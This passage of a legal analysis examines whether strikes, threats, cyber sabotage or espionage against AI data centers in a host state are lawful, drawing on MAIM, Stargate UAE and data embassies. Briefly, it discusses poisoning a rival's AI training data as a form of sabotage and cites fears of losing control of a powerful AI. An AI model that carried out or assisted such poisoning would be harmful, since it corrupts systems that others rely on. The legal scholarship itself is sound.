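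If the strike would stop A's drone attacks for a month, B might satisfy the proportionality rule on either view, provided that the hospital has a backup system. If A could restart the drone software elsewhere within an hour, the interruption would hardly justify destroying 9,500 civilian servers on the ICRC's view. On the American and Israeli view, those servers don't count, so no civilian harm would weigh against the attack if the technicians had gone home and nothing was nearby.

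The two views can also lead to different choices of weapon. Suppose B could disable A's 500 servers just as effectively with a cyber operation. Under the ICRC's view, B would have to do so to spare the civilian servers. Under the other view, B would not have to spare those servers, but it would still have to choose the cyber operation if that was a feasible way to save the technicians.

In his primer, Schmitt takes the minority position that if B can identify the part of a building in military use and strike only that part, the rest remains a civilian object. A missile could rarely limit its damage to one part of a data hall, because fire, smoke and water spread quickly.

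Moffet and Travers argue that bombing a dual-use data center may be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. Their argument would make almost any strike on a shared building illegal. But if the building is a single military objective, B has aimed at a lawful target, and the better objection is that the civilian harm is excessive. Their warning about essential services is more convincing. Damage to the software that controls desalination, for example, could cut off a city's drinking water.

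The ICRC's view seems better for data centers, since it would be strange if one tenant's use of 5% of the servers excluded the other 95% from the calculation. The difference may be smaller in practice than in the example, because B has to consider only the harm it can foresee, and cloud companies do not normally reveal which servers hold a hospital's records.

The technicians are civilians, and B may not target them unless they take a direct part in the fighting. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) summarises the ICRC's criteria, under which a person's act must be likely to cause harm, cause it directly and be designed to help one side against the other. An engineer who maintains the cooling for every tenant is very unlikely to meet them. One who refines a model to identify military targets is more likely to, though lawyers disagree about where the line is.

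### Who must separate military and civilian computing?

Under Article 58 of the protocol and a similar customary rule, parties to a conflict must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under their own control from the effects of attacks. McKenzie and Massingham apply this duty to digital infrastructure and think designers should take it into account.

In their March analysis, Klonowska and Schmitt give three ways armed forces can limit the danger to civilians when they use data centers. They can stay out of data centers that serve civilians. If they need a commercial provider, they can keep their classified data in physically separate facilities, such as the self-contained modules that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If they have to share a building, they can at least avoid one that holds critical civilian data, such as health or banking records.

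South Korea fully separates military data from civilian data. Its defence ministry runs a data center that combines more than a thousand military systems, according to War on the Rocks' *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (2025). North Korean hackers stole about 235 gigabytes of classified files from it, but Klonowska and Schmitt note that the attack did not affect civilian data or services. Separation therefore protected civilians in this case. But it also makes a military data center easier to attack lawfully, because the attacker has fewer civilians to consider, so armed forces have a reason to prefer shared buildings.

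Moffet and Travers argue that states must physically separate military and civilian data centers, just as they should not put a munitions factory in a residential area. The law probably does not go that far, because it requires only what is feasible. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it processors and storage that state-owned data centers cannot provide. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises technology companies, add that cloud companies often run different customers' work on the same machines and separate it with software. When a government buys an ordinary commercial service, physical separation may not be possible.

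They suggest that companies label military workloads and publicise the civilian nature of their sites. Labels would help the company move workloads, but B cannot see the labels from outside and may not believe the publicity.

H's own obligations are less clear. The duty binds parties to a conflict, and a host that stays out of A's war with B is not one. Once B attacks the data center, H becomes a party, but by then it is too late to move the building. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, warn that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians in wartime. UNIDIR considers it an open question who should pay for protection and separation: the host, the state that benefits from the computing, or the provider.

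It would be sensible to divide responsibility according to what each party controls. A's forces decide where to put their software, so A should keep it away from H's hospitals. H controls permits and zoning, so it can require a separate building for military customers and ensure that hospitals and water companies have backups elsewhere. The operator can protect the building. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, told Scientific American that operators could put screens around generators and ventilation equipment.

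A decree that Russian President Vladimir Putin signed in late August lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it adequately, including from drones, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. H could adopt a similar rule, but a host that can take over a data center will find it harder to claim it had no control over what happened there.

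SMEX says data centers should not be lawful targets at all, but current law does not give them that immunity. Even if H or A neglects its precautions, B must still identify a military objective and weigh the civilian harm.

### Could a frontier training site with no military user qualify?

Suppose the data center in H has no military customers and is training a general-purpose model that B fears will give A a decisive lead. Training a commercial product is not military action, so the site's current use does not make it a lawful target. B would need reliable evidence that A's armed forces will use the data center, or that the company is already producing the model for them.

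Under Schmitt's analysis of the Wildberries warehouses, a warehouse full of ordinary electronics does not become a target just because an army might buy some of them, but it may if it regularly passes components to military users. A general-purpose model that anyone can buy resembles the ordinary electronics. But if A's defence ministry has ordered the model for directing drones, the data center has become part of A's military supply chain.

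It is harder to classify a company that is training the successor to a model that A's forces already use. B could reasonably predict that the forces will adopt the new model, but they might find it unreliable or choose a competitor's model. A signed order and a delivery date would make B's case much stronger.

B would also have to show a definite military advantage. The Pentagon's manual does not require the advantage to be immediate, so stopping a military model due next month could count. But the ICRC's commentary on the protocol excludes "potential or indeterminate advantages", and the benefit of stopping an unfinished model will often fit that description. Preventing A from dominating the world economy does not count, because that advantage is not military.

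The Yandex strikes come closest to an attack on AI training, since Mint reports that the three sites housed AI supercomputers. But according to UA.News, Ukraine meant to disrupt military planning and communications. If the sites did support those activities, Ukraine could argue that they were lawful targets whether or not they were used to train AI. Joseph Jarnacki, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, still thought the strikes probably broke humanitarian law.

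A MAIM strike in peacetime would be even harder to justify, because there would be no fighting yet for the data center to support. On the first day of a war, B may bomb an enemy's warplanes because they are military by nature, but it would have to justify bombing the data center by its current or intended use. B might argue that a sufficiently powerful model is a weapon, but it would still need evidence that A intends to use it as one.

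Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also fear that a state could lose control of a very powerful AI. Even if B was right about that danger, it would have little basis for calling the data center a military objective, because preventing an accident is not in itself a military advantage, however many people the accident might kill.

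## Is it lawful to threaten such a facility in peacetime?

Suppose that, in peacetime, a company from A is training a model in H, and B announces that it will disable the project if the model comes close to doing AI research without human help. H cannot invoke neutrality when there is no war, but it loses very little protection, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter still prohibits force and threats of force against its territory.

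### When is a warning an unlawful threat?

The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be unlawful, for whatever reason. A state may threaten to shoot back at an invader, because shooting back would be lawful. It may not threaten force to take another state's territory, or to make that state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". Threatening force to make H shut down a data center is close to the last example.

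The Court's rule does not treat threats more leniently than strikes, although defenders of deterrence might argue that it should because a successful threat prevents violence. The Court noted that no state in the case, including those that defended nuclear deterrence, claimed a right to threaten force it could not lawfully use.

It is harder to say when a general doctrine counts as a threat. Some states argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. The Court answered that this depends on whether the particular use of force the state has in mind would violate the Charter. By that test, a statement that B "will not let any rival dominate AI" probably isn't a threat of force, since B names no target and could keep its word through spying or export controls. The statement becomes a threat as B adds details such as a site, a deadline and a weapon.

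In 2007 an arbitral tribunal applied the rule to a commercial facility, an oil rig that a Canadian company was using in disputed waters under a licence from Guyana. A Surinamese patrol had ordered the rig to leave within 12 hours or face the consequences. The tribunal held that Suriname had threatened force in breach of the Charter, although nobody fired and the patrol had spoken only to the rig's crew.

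In their proposal for MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to communicate their escalation ladders clearly. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) expects capable states to threaten any AI project they see as an imminent danger to their survival. Clear ladders may prevent misunderstandings, but they create a legal difficulty for MAIM because the more clearly B says it would bomb a data center in H, the more easily H can show that B has threatened force.

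B is threatening force against H because the missile would land there. This is true even if B never mentions H and insists that its quarrel is only with A. A's claim under Article 2(4) is weaker, for the same reason that A usually cannot treat an attack on its company's building abroad as an attack on itself. A could instead complain that B is trying to coerce it.

Iran's threats of autumn 2026 came after a war had begun, but the same rule applies to them. Ghalibaf's warning was meant to dictate economic choices, and governments that Iran had been bombing for months could reasonably take "enforcement" to mean force. Rezaei more plainly threatened to strike data centers if the United States resumed the war. A new American attack would give Iran a right of self-defence against the United States, but it would not by itself make it lawful to bomb an unfinished data center in the UAE. His threat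 was therefore probably unlawful.

H cannot answer an unlawful threat with force, because a threat is not an armed attack. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) makes this point about Iran, whose statements about destroying Israel did not entitle Israel to bomb it in June 2025. H can protest, take the matter to the Security Council, and suspend some of its obligations to B until B withdraws the threat.

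### Self-defence before an attack

B's threat would be lawful if B had a right to carry it out. Since nobody has attacked B, it would have to claim self-defence against an attack that has not happened. Marko Milanovic distinguishes three views of when a state may use force in self-defence, which Middle East Eye summarised during the June 2025 war. The strictest view allows force only after an attack has occurred. The middle view also allows force to stop an imminent attack, which lawyers call anticipatory self-defence. The broadest view allows preventive self-defence against a danger that may arise later, especially one that threatens the state's existence. Milanovic says most international lawyers consider the broadest view "legally untenable".

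The classic test for anticipatory self-defence comes from a raid into a third country. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Upper Canada held Navy Island in the Niagara River, and an American steamboat, the *Caroline*, was bringing them men and supplies from New York. The United States was officially neutral. One American died when Canadian militiamen crossed the border at night, drove off the crew, set the boat on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls.

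Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later told Britain that it would have to prove an "instant, overwhelming" need for self-defence, one that gave it no other option and no time to deliberate. Britain would also have to show that its raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain had evidence that the boat was about to carry more rebels. Forcese's *Impasse* recounts that an American captured in the raid swore he had heard the crew told to sleep well because they would be ferrying men the next day. It also quotes the complaint that the American authorities were "either unwilling or unable" to prevent attacks on Canada.

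The raid supports B's case somewhat, since it suggests that a state may sometimes act on the territory of a host that has not attacked it. But it is a weak precedent for striking early. *The Merits of the Case* quotes an English lawyer who wrote in 1842 that the rebels were already firing on the British frontier day and night. The chapter also cites a modern historian who thought that even this raid hardly met Webster's test.

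A training run in H looks much less like an attack than the *Caroline*'s voyages did. B would come closer to meeting the test if A were about to launch an AI-run cyberattack on B's power grid from the data center, and H knew but refused to intervene. But if A's model might give A that ability next year, B still has time to deliberate.

H's control over the site also gives B an alternative to force. A government that has decided to build a dangerous system is unlikely to stop because B asks. H may have no stake in the system and can cut off the electricity, so B would have to ask H before it could claim that force was necessary. In this respect, B would find it harder to justify bombing A's project in H than bombing the same project in A.

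### Osirak, Syria and Iran

Israel's attacks on nuclear sites are the closest precedents for preventive strikes on a technology project. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor that it believed would produce material for nuclear weapons. Israel claimed anticipatory self-defence, according to the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*.

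UN Security Council *Resolution 487 (1981)* strongly condemned Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a clear violation of the Charter and called on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof". It also recognised every state's right to develop technology for peaceful purposes and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The resolution passed by 15 votes to 0, with the United States in favour.

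H could rely on nearly every part of that resolution if B bombed a commercial data center. B could respond that the Council noted that Iraq had accepted international inspections and that the inspectors were satisfied with them, whereas no comparable agency inspects AI training. B could add that the American ambassador said her government objected only to Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means, so the United States had not ruled out preventive strikes in every case.

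These differences might help B's case against A, but they help it less against H. Iraq hosted the reactor and was also the state whose intentions Israel feared. Osirak was foreign-built too, since France had supplied the reactor, but Israel did not claim to be defending itself against France. In B's case, the feared state is A, and H has in effect lent out the site.

In 2007 Israel bombed another reactor, at Al-Kibar in Syria. It did not admit the attack until 2018, and the Security Council took no action. The muted response may show that states were glad to see the reactor gone. It is poor evidence of a new legal rule, because Israel gave no legal justification at the time for other states to accept or reject.

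The argument resumed in June 2025, when Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and the United States joined in. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) concludes that the strikes were not lawful self-defence, but its *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* argues that Israel acted lawfully against an imminent Iranian attack. According to Just Security, several Western governments, including the United States, France and Germany, reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence.

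The defenders of the strikes therefore tried to show that Iran was about to attack. Middle East Eye, reporting on the second, larger campaign in February 2026, explains that this requires clear evidence of an intention to strike and a narrow window in which to prevent it. Milanovic found neither, and doubted that it was necessary to attack while negotiations were under way. B would find it even harder to make this case against an AI project, since Iran had at least threatened Israel, while a company that trains a general-purpose model may have threatened nobody.

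### Countermeasures and necessity

If the self-defence argument fails, B could look for an excuse in the law of state responsibility. Countermeasures under that law let a state break an obligation to another state to make that state stop a wrong. Under the International Law Commission's articles, B may take them only against the state responsible for the wrong. They may not involve the threat or use of force, so they cannot justify a missile strike on anyone.

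Countermeasures might excuse a milder act, such as a cyber operation that interrupts the training run without damaging anything. But B would first have to identify a wrong by A, and no general rule forbids A from training a powerful model. Even if A had broken a treaty limiting training runs, B would still wrong H, because the operation would affect equipment there. The Commission's commentary explains that a countermeasure against one state does not excuse the breach of an obligation to another.

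B might reply that H has itself committed a wrong by tolerating a dangerous activity. This argument has some basis in the International Court of Justice's nuclear weapons opinion, which recognised a general obligation on states to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. B could argue by analogy that H must not let a company build something that endangers B's population. No court has extended the obligation to AI, and even if one did, B could complain and perhaps take non-forcible countermeasures, but it would not gain a right to bomb the facility.

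The Court strictly separates the host's fault from the right to intervene, as its ruling on a 1946 British operation shows. After mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors, Britain swept the channel without Albania's consent. In 1949 the Court held that Albania was responsible for failing to warn the ships, but that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the mines. B's fears about a model in H would be far more speculative than Britain's fears about the mines, which had already damaged its ships.

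Necessity is more promising for B, because a state can invoke it even against a state that has done nothing wrong. But under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it wrongs or of the international community. A state that has contributed to the danger may not rely on necessity.

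In 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British territorial waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn off its oil. The Commission cites the episode as an example of necessity, and no state protested. An attack on the data center would also target private property with links to a third country in order to prevent a disaster, but the data center is a working building on H's territory, whereas the ship was an abandoned wreck on the high seas. Most lawyers hold that necessity cannot excuse a use of force against another state.

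Necessity could more plausibly excuse a brief, non-forcible interruption of the training run. The Court said in a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube that a distant peril may count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. That would help B if B could prove that the model would cause a catastrophe, but experts disagree about whether it would. Necessity would also be harder for B to invoke if B were racing to build a similar model, since H could argue that B had helped to create the danger.

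### Cyber sabotage and espionage

Many of the measures on the MAIM escalation ladder are less severe than a missile strike. The weaker the measure, the less relevant Article 2(4) is, and the more B's position depends on rules that states have not settled.

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully use cyber sabotage to slow China's AI development. They concentrate on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong things. They think this is unlikely to count as a use of force, and they doubt that most cyber operations do, including many that disrupt or disable a system. The best-known possible exception is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Many lawyers call it a use of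 force, but Corn and Jensen know of no state that has said so.

A cyberattack that made transformers burn or pumps fail would be easier to classify as a use of force, because its effects would resemble those of a bomb. It is less clear whether an operation counts as one if it leaves every machine intact but stops a cluster worth billions from working for a month. The Dutch government said in 2019 that it could not rule out treating a cyber operation with very serious economic effects as a use of force, but few states have gone that far.

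For acts short of force, the main limit that states accept is the rule against intervention. A state breaks this rule when it uses coercion over a matter that another state is free to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think that poisoning data could breach the rule if the aim was to dictate China's conduct or take away one of its protected choices. Careful sabotage without such an aim might break no rule of international law. They add that they are describing what the law permits, not recommending it.

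That analysis concerns a rival's own AI research. Putting the project in H changes the analysis because H has its own protected choices, including which industries to allow on its territory. B may not be coercing H if it secretly corrupts A's data and makes no demand, but it clearly is if it tells H that the failures will continue until H expels A's company. A deterrent threat must be communicated to work, so B may find announced sabotage harder to defend than secret sabotage, even when the technical operation is identical.

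Sovereignty is the other obstacle, and states disagree about what it requires. France said in 2019 that unauthorised penetration of its computer systems by another state may violate its sovereignty. The African Union's common position of 2024 treats any unauthorised access to a state's systems as a violation, however little harm it causes. Germany accepts that sovereignty is a binding rule but says operations with negligible effects do not violate it. Britain has said since 2018 that sovereignty creates no prohibition on cyber operations beyond the rule against intervention. The Pentagon's general counsel said in 2020 that there was too little state practice to show that customary international law generally forbids cyber operations in another state's territory without its consent.

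The same poisoned file in H would therefore be unlawful on the African view and possibly lawful on the British one. An operation that disabled a large cluster would probably meet the German threshold, but one that made a model slightly less accurate might not. The question arises even though the victim is a foreign company, because H's sovereignty covers computers on its territory whoever owns them.

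Espionage is the least serious of these threats. International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, although H's criminal law will forbid it. B's method may still break a rule. If its officers enter the data center in H to copy files, they act on H's territory without consent, and many lawyers would call that a breach of sovereignty. Copying the same files remotely from B is lawful on most accounts, though not on the African Union's. A threat to spy on H is not a threat of force, but H can expel diplomats and prosecute agents.

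### When would an attack start an armed conflict with H?

A missile strike would immediately start an armed conflict with H, as Iran's strikes did with the UAE and Bahrain. Klonowska and Schmitt write in Just Security that Iran's attacks on American bases might have raised separate questions about fighting an enemy on neutral territory, but that its attacks on other targets, including the Amazon sites, left no doubt that an armed conflict had begun. A commercial data center is like those other targets because it is ordinary property under H's law.

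The lawfulness of a cyber operation depends in large part on whether it causes physical damage. The table gives the probable legal position for each measure, assuming that B acts deliberately from outside H.

| B's action | Is it a use of force against H? | Does it start an armed conflict with H? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile strike on the data center | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack that burns transformers or wrecks cooling equipment | Probably | Probably |
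| Cyberattack that stops the cluster without physical damage | Disputed | Unsettled |
| Data poisoning that spoils the model | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Copying files | No | No |

An act can start an armed conflict without being an armed attack, which is what permits self-defence. If a cyberattack burned out one transformer, the law of armed conflict might apply between B and H, but on the International Court of Justice's view the damage might be too slight for H to use force in self-defence. The United States rejects this severity requirement and holds that any unlawful use of force is enough to permit self-defence.

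If B's agents set fire to the cooling plant and everyone takes it for an accident, H may be in an armed conflict without knowing it. States can also choose to overlook sabotage that might legally have started a conflict. Iran did not respond as if it were at war after Stuxnet damaged its equipment. But B cannot count on H to overlook an explosion that the public has seen.

### The case for acting early

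B's best argument rests on the size of the danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that the default course of AI development is likely to end in human extinction, mainly because developers do not know how to control systems much more capable than people. If that is right, B cannot wait to be attacked before defending itself, because it may have no chance to act after the model is finished. B would say that Webster wrote his test in the age of steamboats and that the test should now be whether this is the last opportunity to prevent the harm.

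Some lawyers already interpret imminence in roughly this way. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, the association's Federica D'Alessandra said that the legality of striking Iran depended on whether the country was assembling a nuclear weapon at that moment, which might justify a "last window" response. B could add that it had warned everyone, asked H to stop the project, and chosen the least violent method that would work.

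The argument is serious, but it stretches self-defence beyond its purpose. The last-window view changes when a state may respond to an attack, but it still requires an attacker. If B fears that A will use the model to disarm it, A is a possible attacker, though B would still need evidence that A had decided to strike. If B fears that nobody will be able to control the model, it is anticipating a possible accident and not an armed attack. Article 51 of the Charter does not cover accidents, even one that might be worse than any war.

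Uncertainty is also a practical problem. B would have to predict what an unfinished model will be able to do and how people will use it, whereas a satellite can photograph a missile on its launcher. If a rule allowed force based on such predictions, any state could invoke it, including one that wanted to cripple a commercial rival. Even Barnett and Scher think a world in which states hold back AI by threatening sabotage carries a high risk of war, and they prefer an international agreement to halt dangerous development.

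The law could change. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen describe a wide gap between international lawyers, who broadly agreed that the February 2026 strikes on Iran were illegal, and the many governments that reacted mildly or supportively. They ask whether states are returning to the idea of an act that is "illegal but legitimate", or to a law of self-preservation. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* replies that the strikes clearly breached Article 2(4).

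The reply seems right about the present law. According to Open Legal Blog Archive (2026), the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, argued in April that the United States was acting within the recognised law of self-defence, and cited years of Iranian attacks on the United States, Israel and others. Even if the United States read the facts generously, it relied on the existing rule and did not ask other states to accept a new right of prevention.

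Government reactions help B even less when the target is in a third country. States that had reacted mildly to the bombing of Iran objected more strongly to Iran's attacks on its neighbours, which the Security Council condemned with no votes against. Those neighbours hosted American forces, whereas H may host only a company.

B could lawfully use force if the Security Council authorised it, which the Council may do against a threat to the peace even when no attack is imminent. Nothing in the Charter prevents the Council from finding that an AI project is such a threat. But the United States and China are the most likely candidates for A and B, and either could veto the authorisation.

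States could also agree on limits by treaty. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that in 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not joined. A treaty can bind its members to stop training and provide for inspections and penalties among them, but it cannot take away the Charter rights of a host that never signed it. Without Council authorisation or a real case of self-defence, the members would need H's agreement to strike lawfully.

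## What does the host state's consent change?

If H validly consents to a strike on a data center in its territory, the strike does not violate H's rights as long as it stays within the limits of that consent. This follows from Article 20 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which applies the same rule to any act by one state that another consents to.

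Consent protects the acting state only against complaints from H. Suppose H lets A's air force run targeting software on servers in H. A does not wrong H by running it. But H cannot give away B's rights, so B can still object to anything it could have objected to without H's consent.

In an example from the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state that lets another state's commercial aircraft cross its airspace has not consented to flights carrying troops. Similarly, if H permits a commercial cloud, it has not consented to A's army directing a war from it.

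The commission also says that the state must express its consent freely and clearly. Consent can't be presumed because the state would have agreed if asked. Fraud, corruption or coercion can invalidate it. The person who gives it must have the authority to do so, and who has that authority depends on what is being allowed, since a search of an embassy is a much smaller matter than a military base. If H agrees only after the act, Article 20 does not apply, though H may have given up its right to complain.

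### Five things H might agree to

A government that "hosts an AI project" may have agreed to a building, to foreign control of it, to military workloads, to inspection or shutdown at another state's request, or to an ally's strike. It can agree to any of these without agreeing to the others.

Constructing the data center raises the fewest problems. A private company from A needs permits under H's law, and Article 20 matters only if A's government itself builds the center. The authorities that handle land, imports and electricity can usually approve the project. They can also attach conditions or revoke the permits, though H may then owe the investor compensation. H cannot waive the rights of a neighbouring state whose river the cooling plant pollutes.

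Foreign control can consist of only a company's lease. But if A's officials want to exercise public powers in H, such as searching the data halls or detaining an employee, H's government has to agree, normally by treaty. A state-owned landlord could not agree to that on H's behalf. The treaty should set how long the arrangement lasts and how to end it, because H may not be free to withdraw from a fixed-term treaty early. H's agreement with A does not change the duties H owes B.

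H's central government decides whether to allow military workloads, and it can limit its consent to certain uses, such as payroll but not targeting. Consent makes A's use lawful as between A and H, but it may damage H's position towards B, because H can no longer claim it did not know about the use. It may also put H in breach of its duties as a neutral.

If A's forces ignore H's restrictions, H's remedy depends partly on where those forces are. Under the UN's 1974 Definition of Aggression, a state commits aggression if its armed forces in another country break the terms on which that country admitted them. That rule suits troops stationed in H but fits badly if A's officers are at home and only their software is in H.

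H needs nobody's consent under Article 20 to inspect or shut down a data center itself. Foreign officials need H's consent to do either, and H can specify who may enter, what they may examine and for how long. An inspector who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, would probably exceed that permission. Under a 2024 US programme, data centers in the Middle East could receive chips more easily if they accepted on-site inspections by American officials, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. The host government might also have had to give assurances about secure use. H's agreement with the inspecting state does not cancel the operator's contractual rights, and if A's armed forces own some of the servers, H cannot waive A's immunity from having them seized.

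H might invite an ally to bomb the data center if, for example, an armed group had taken it over and was using its AI to attack power grids. The invitation has to come from someone who can bind the state in matters of war, such as the head of government. The commission doubts whether a regional authority can invite foreign troops. H can specify the target and time of the strike, and can withdraw its consent until the ally fires. Its consent does not remove the legal protection of the technicians inside. If A's soldiers are running the servers with H's permission, the strike is also a use of force against A, and H's consent cannot excuse that.

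H could also agree in a treaty to let the other members strike a forbidden training site years later. Lawyers disagree about whether that consent still counts if H objects at the time of the strike. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the union authorised a force of 5,000 for Burundi and raised the possibility of using this power. Burundi refused, and the union never sent the force. The safer view is that H can withdraw its consent to a strike at any time, even if doing so breaks the treaty.

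### Stargate UAE

The host government is closely involved in Stargate UAE, the campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is paying for and building it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The UAE would therefore find it hard to argue that it knew nothing about a large military customer.

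The partners plan a 1-gigawatt cluster within a 5-gigawatt campus. In August an executive at Khazna, the Emirati company building the data halls, said that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and that workers were installing equipment inside, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 megawatts as almost finished. But late that month, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) found it unclear how far the work had progressed. None of these reports describes any capacity as running.

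In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported that the UAE was likely to spread the other 4 gigawatts across the country, put some facilities underground and add air defences. Two of its sources also said the first phase was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

The bargain between the US and the UAE is mostly about chips, money and China. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. In return, according to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the project as closely coordinated with the US government. But Maccioni reported later in 2025 that American concerns about the UAE's links to China were still holding up the campus deal.

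The US Commerce Department set out the current export conditions in July in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). A supplier can send advanced AI chips to the UAE without a licence only if the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list includes UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Oracle and Amazon. State ownership alone does not qualify a company. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise. To keep them, the two companies must become American companies by then or apply again. An export rule in November kept the licence requirement and the exception for approved recipients.

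The July rule is more explicit about the Emirati armed forces than about the American ones. It names the UAE's defence ministry and armed forces as approved recipients of the chips, and one of its aims is to equip the UAE's defence establishment to "support U.S. interests in the Middle East". The department credits the UAE with "a key role" in advancing American interests during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. This statement is awkward for the Emirati government, which told Iran it would give the campaign no territory or logistical support.

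None of this shows that anyone will run military workloads at Stargate. The chips for the armed forces could go to another building, and Reuters' sources said officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The rule neither permits nor forbids American military workloads at the site. If the UAE had published a ban on using Stargate for attacks, it could have shown Iran a written limit on its consent, though Iran might have doubted that the ban was enforced.

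### Military bases have rules for war

Governments that host foreign bases have often bargained over how those bases may be used in a war. In 1952 Britain and the United States announced that they would decide jointly on the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency. Under notes exchanged in 1960, the United States must consult Japan before launching combat operations from bases there, except in Japan's own defence. The 2008 agreement between the United States and Iraq went further and prohibited the use of Iraqi land, sea or air for attacks on other countries.

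Consultation may not amount to a veto, and a host with few soldiers of its own may be unable to stop an ally that ignores these clauses. But the clauses do record what the host agreed to. If American forces had attacked Iran from Iraq in 2009, Iraq could have pointed to a published clause that prohibited it.

The July export rule has no comparable clause. It does not provide for armed conflict, require anyone to tell the UAE before a foreign military starts using the chips, or give the UAE a right to suspend a service. An export rule is not the natural place for such terms. They could be in the contracts between G42, OpenAI and Oracle, which are not public.

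A data-center agreement also needs different terms from a basing agreement, because H cannot watch workloads as it can watch aircraft. A useful clause would require the operator to notify H before taking on a military customer and to suspend that customer if H ordered it. If military customers had a separate building, H could turn off their servers without disconnecting its own banks.

Luxembourg's public agreement to host Estonian government data covers control of the site more fully than Stargate's published terms do. The two countries signed it on 20 June 2017, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill by which Luxembourg's parliament approved it. Under Article 2, Luxembourg leases premises in full working condition to Estonia and gives Estonia's representative access to them.

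The agreement also defines force majeure, which excuses a party from its obligations, as an unforeseeable event that is beyond the parties' control, is not due to their error or negligence, and prevents them from performing (ComplexDiscovery, *Luxembourg Info Agreement*, 2022). A surprise missile strike would probably qualify, but an attack that B had threatened for months might not, because the parties could have foreseen it. A contract for a site like Stargate should therefore mention war by name.

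### Does a data embassy help?

A data embassy is a facility that the host state agrees to treat as inviolable or as subject to another state's law. The best-known one is Estonia's site in Luxembourg. Estonia keeps copies of government data there and can run its most critical services from it, according to e-Estonia's *data embassy*. Although the data center is not an ordinary embassy, Estonia controls it and it has immunity like an embassy's. Monaco opened a similar site in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

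Estonia wanted a treaty because it was unsure whether the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects embassies, would also protect servers. Laura Kask, an Estonian lawyer, explained in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first to test the question in court.

Article 3 of the agreement deals with inviolability, which in diplomatic law means that the host's officials may not enter or search the premises without permission. Inviolability does not make the premises foreign territory. A data embassy, like an ordinary embassy, is on the host's territory, so a missile that hits Estonia's servers in Luxembourg violates Luxembourg's territory.

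This inviolability does not bind B either, because a treaty between Estonia and Luxembourg creates no duties for other states. B must already respect Luxembourg's territory under the UN Charter and spare civilian objects under the law of armed conflict. Calling the data center an "embassy" adds little to those protections. If Estonia ran live targeting software there, B could consider the servers a military objective whatever the two governments called them.

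Gulf governments have considered using the idea for much larger projects. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment. It would let a foreign government have a data center for its own use under its own law, and let private companies keep customers' data in Saudi Arabia under the law of another state. Emirati proposals for "digital embassies" have a similar purpose. Such arrangements could reassure foreign customers who fear that the host will read or seize their data.

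They would also make it harder for the host to deal with a complaint from B. A host that has promised not to enter a building cannot easily find out what is running there, and if it has promised to keep the premises in full working condition, cutting the power may break the agreement. This problem is unlikely with a small archive of land records but might arise with a gigawatt cluster that has military customers, so H should keep an explicit right to suspend any workload that directs attacks.

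### Asking the host to stop the workload

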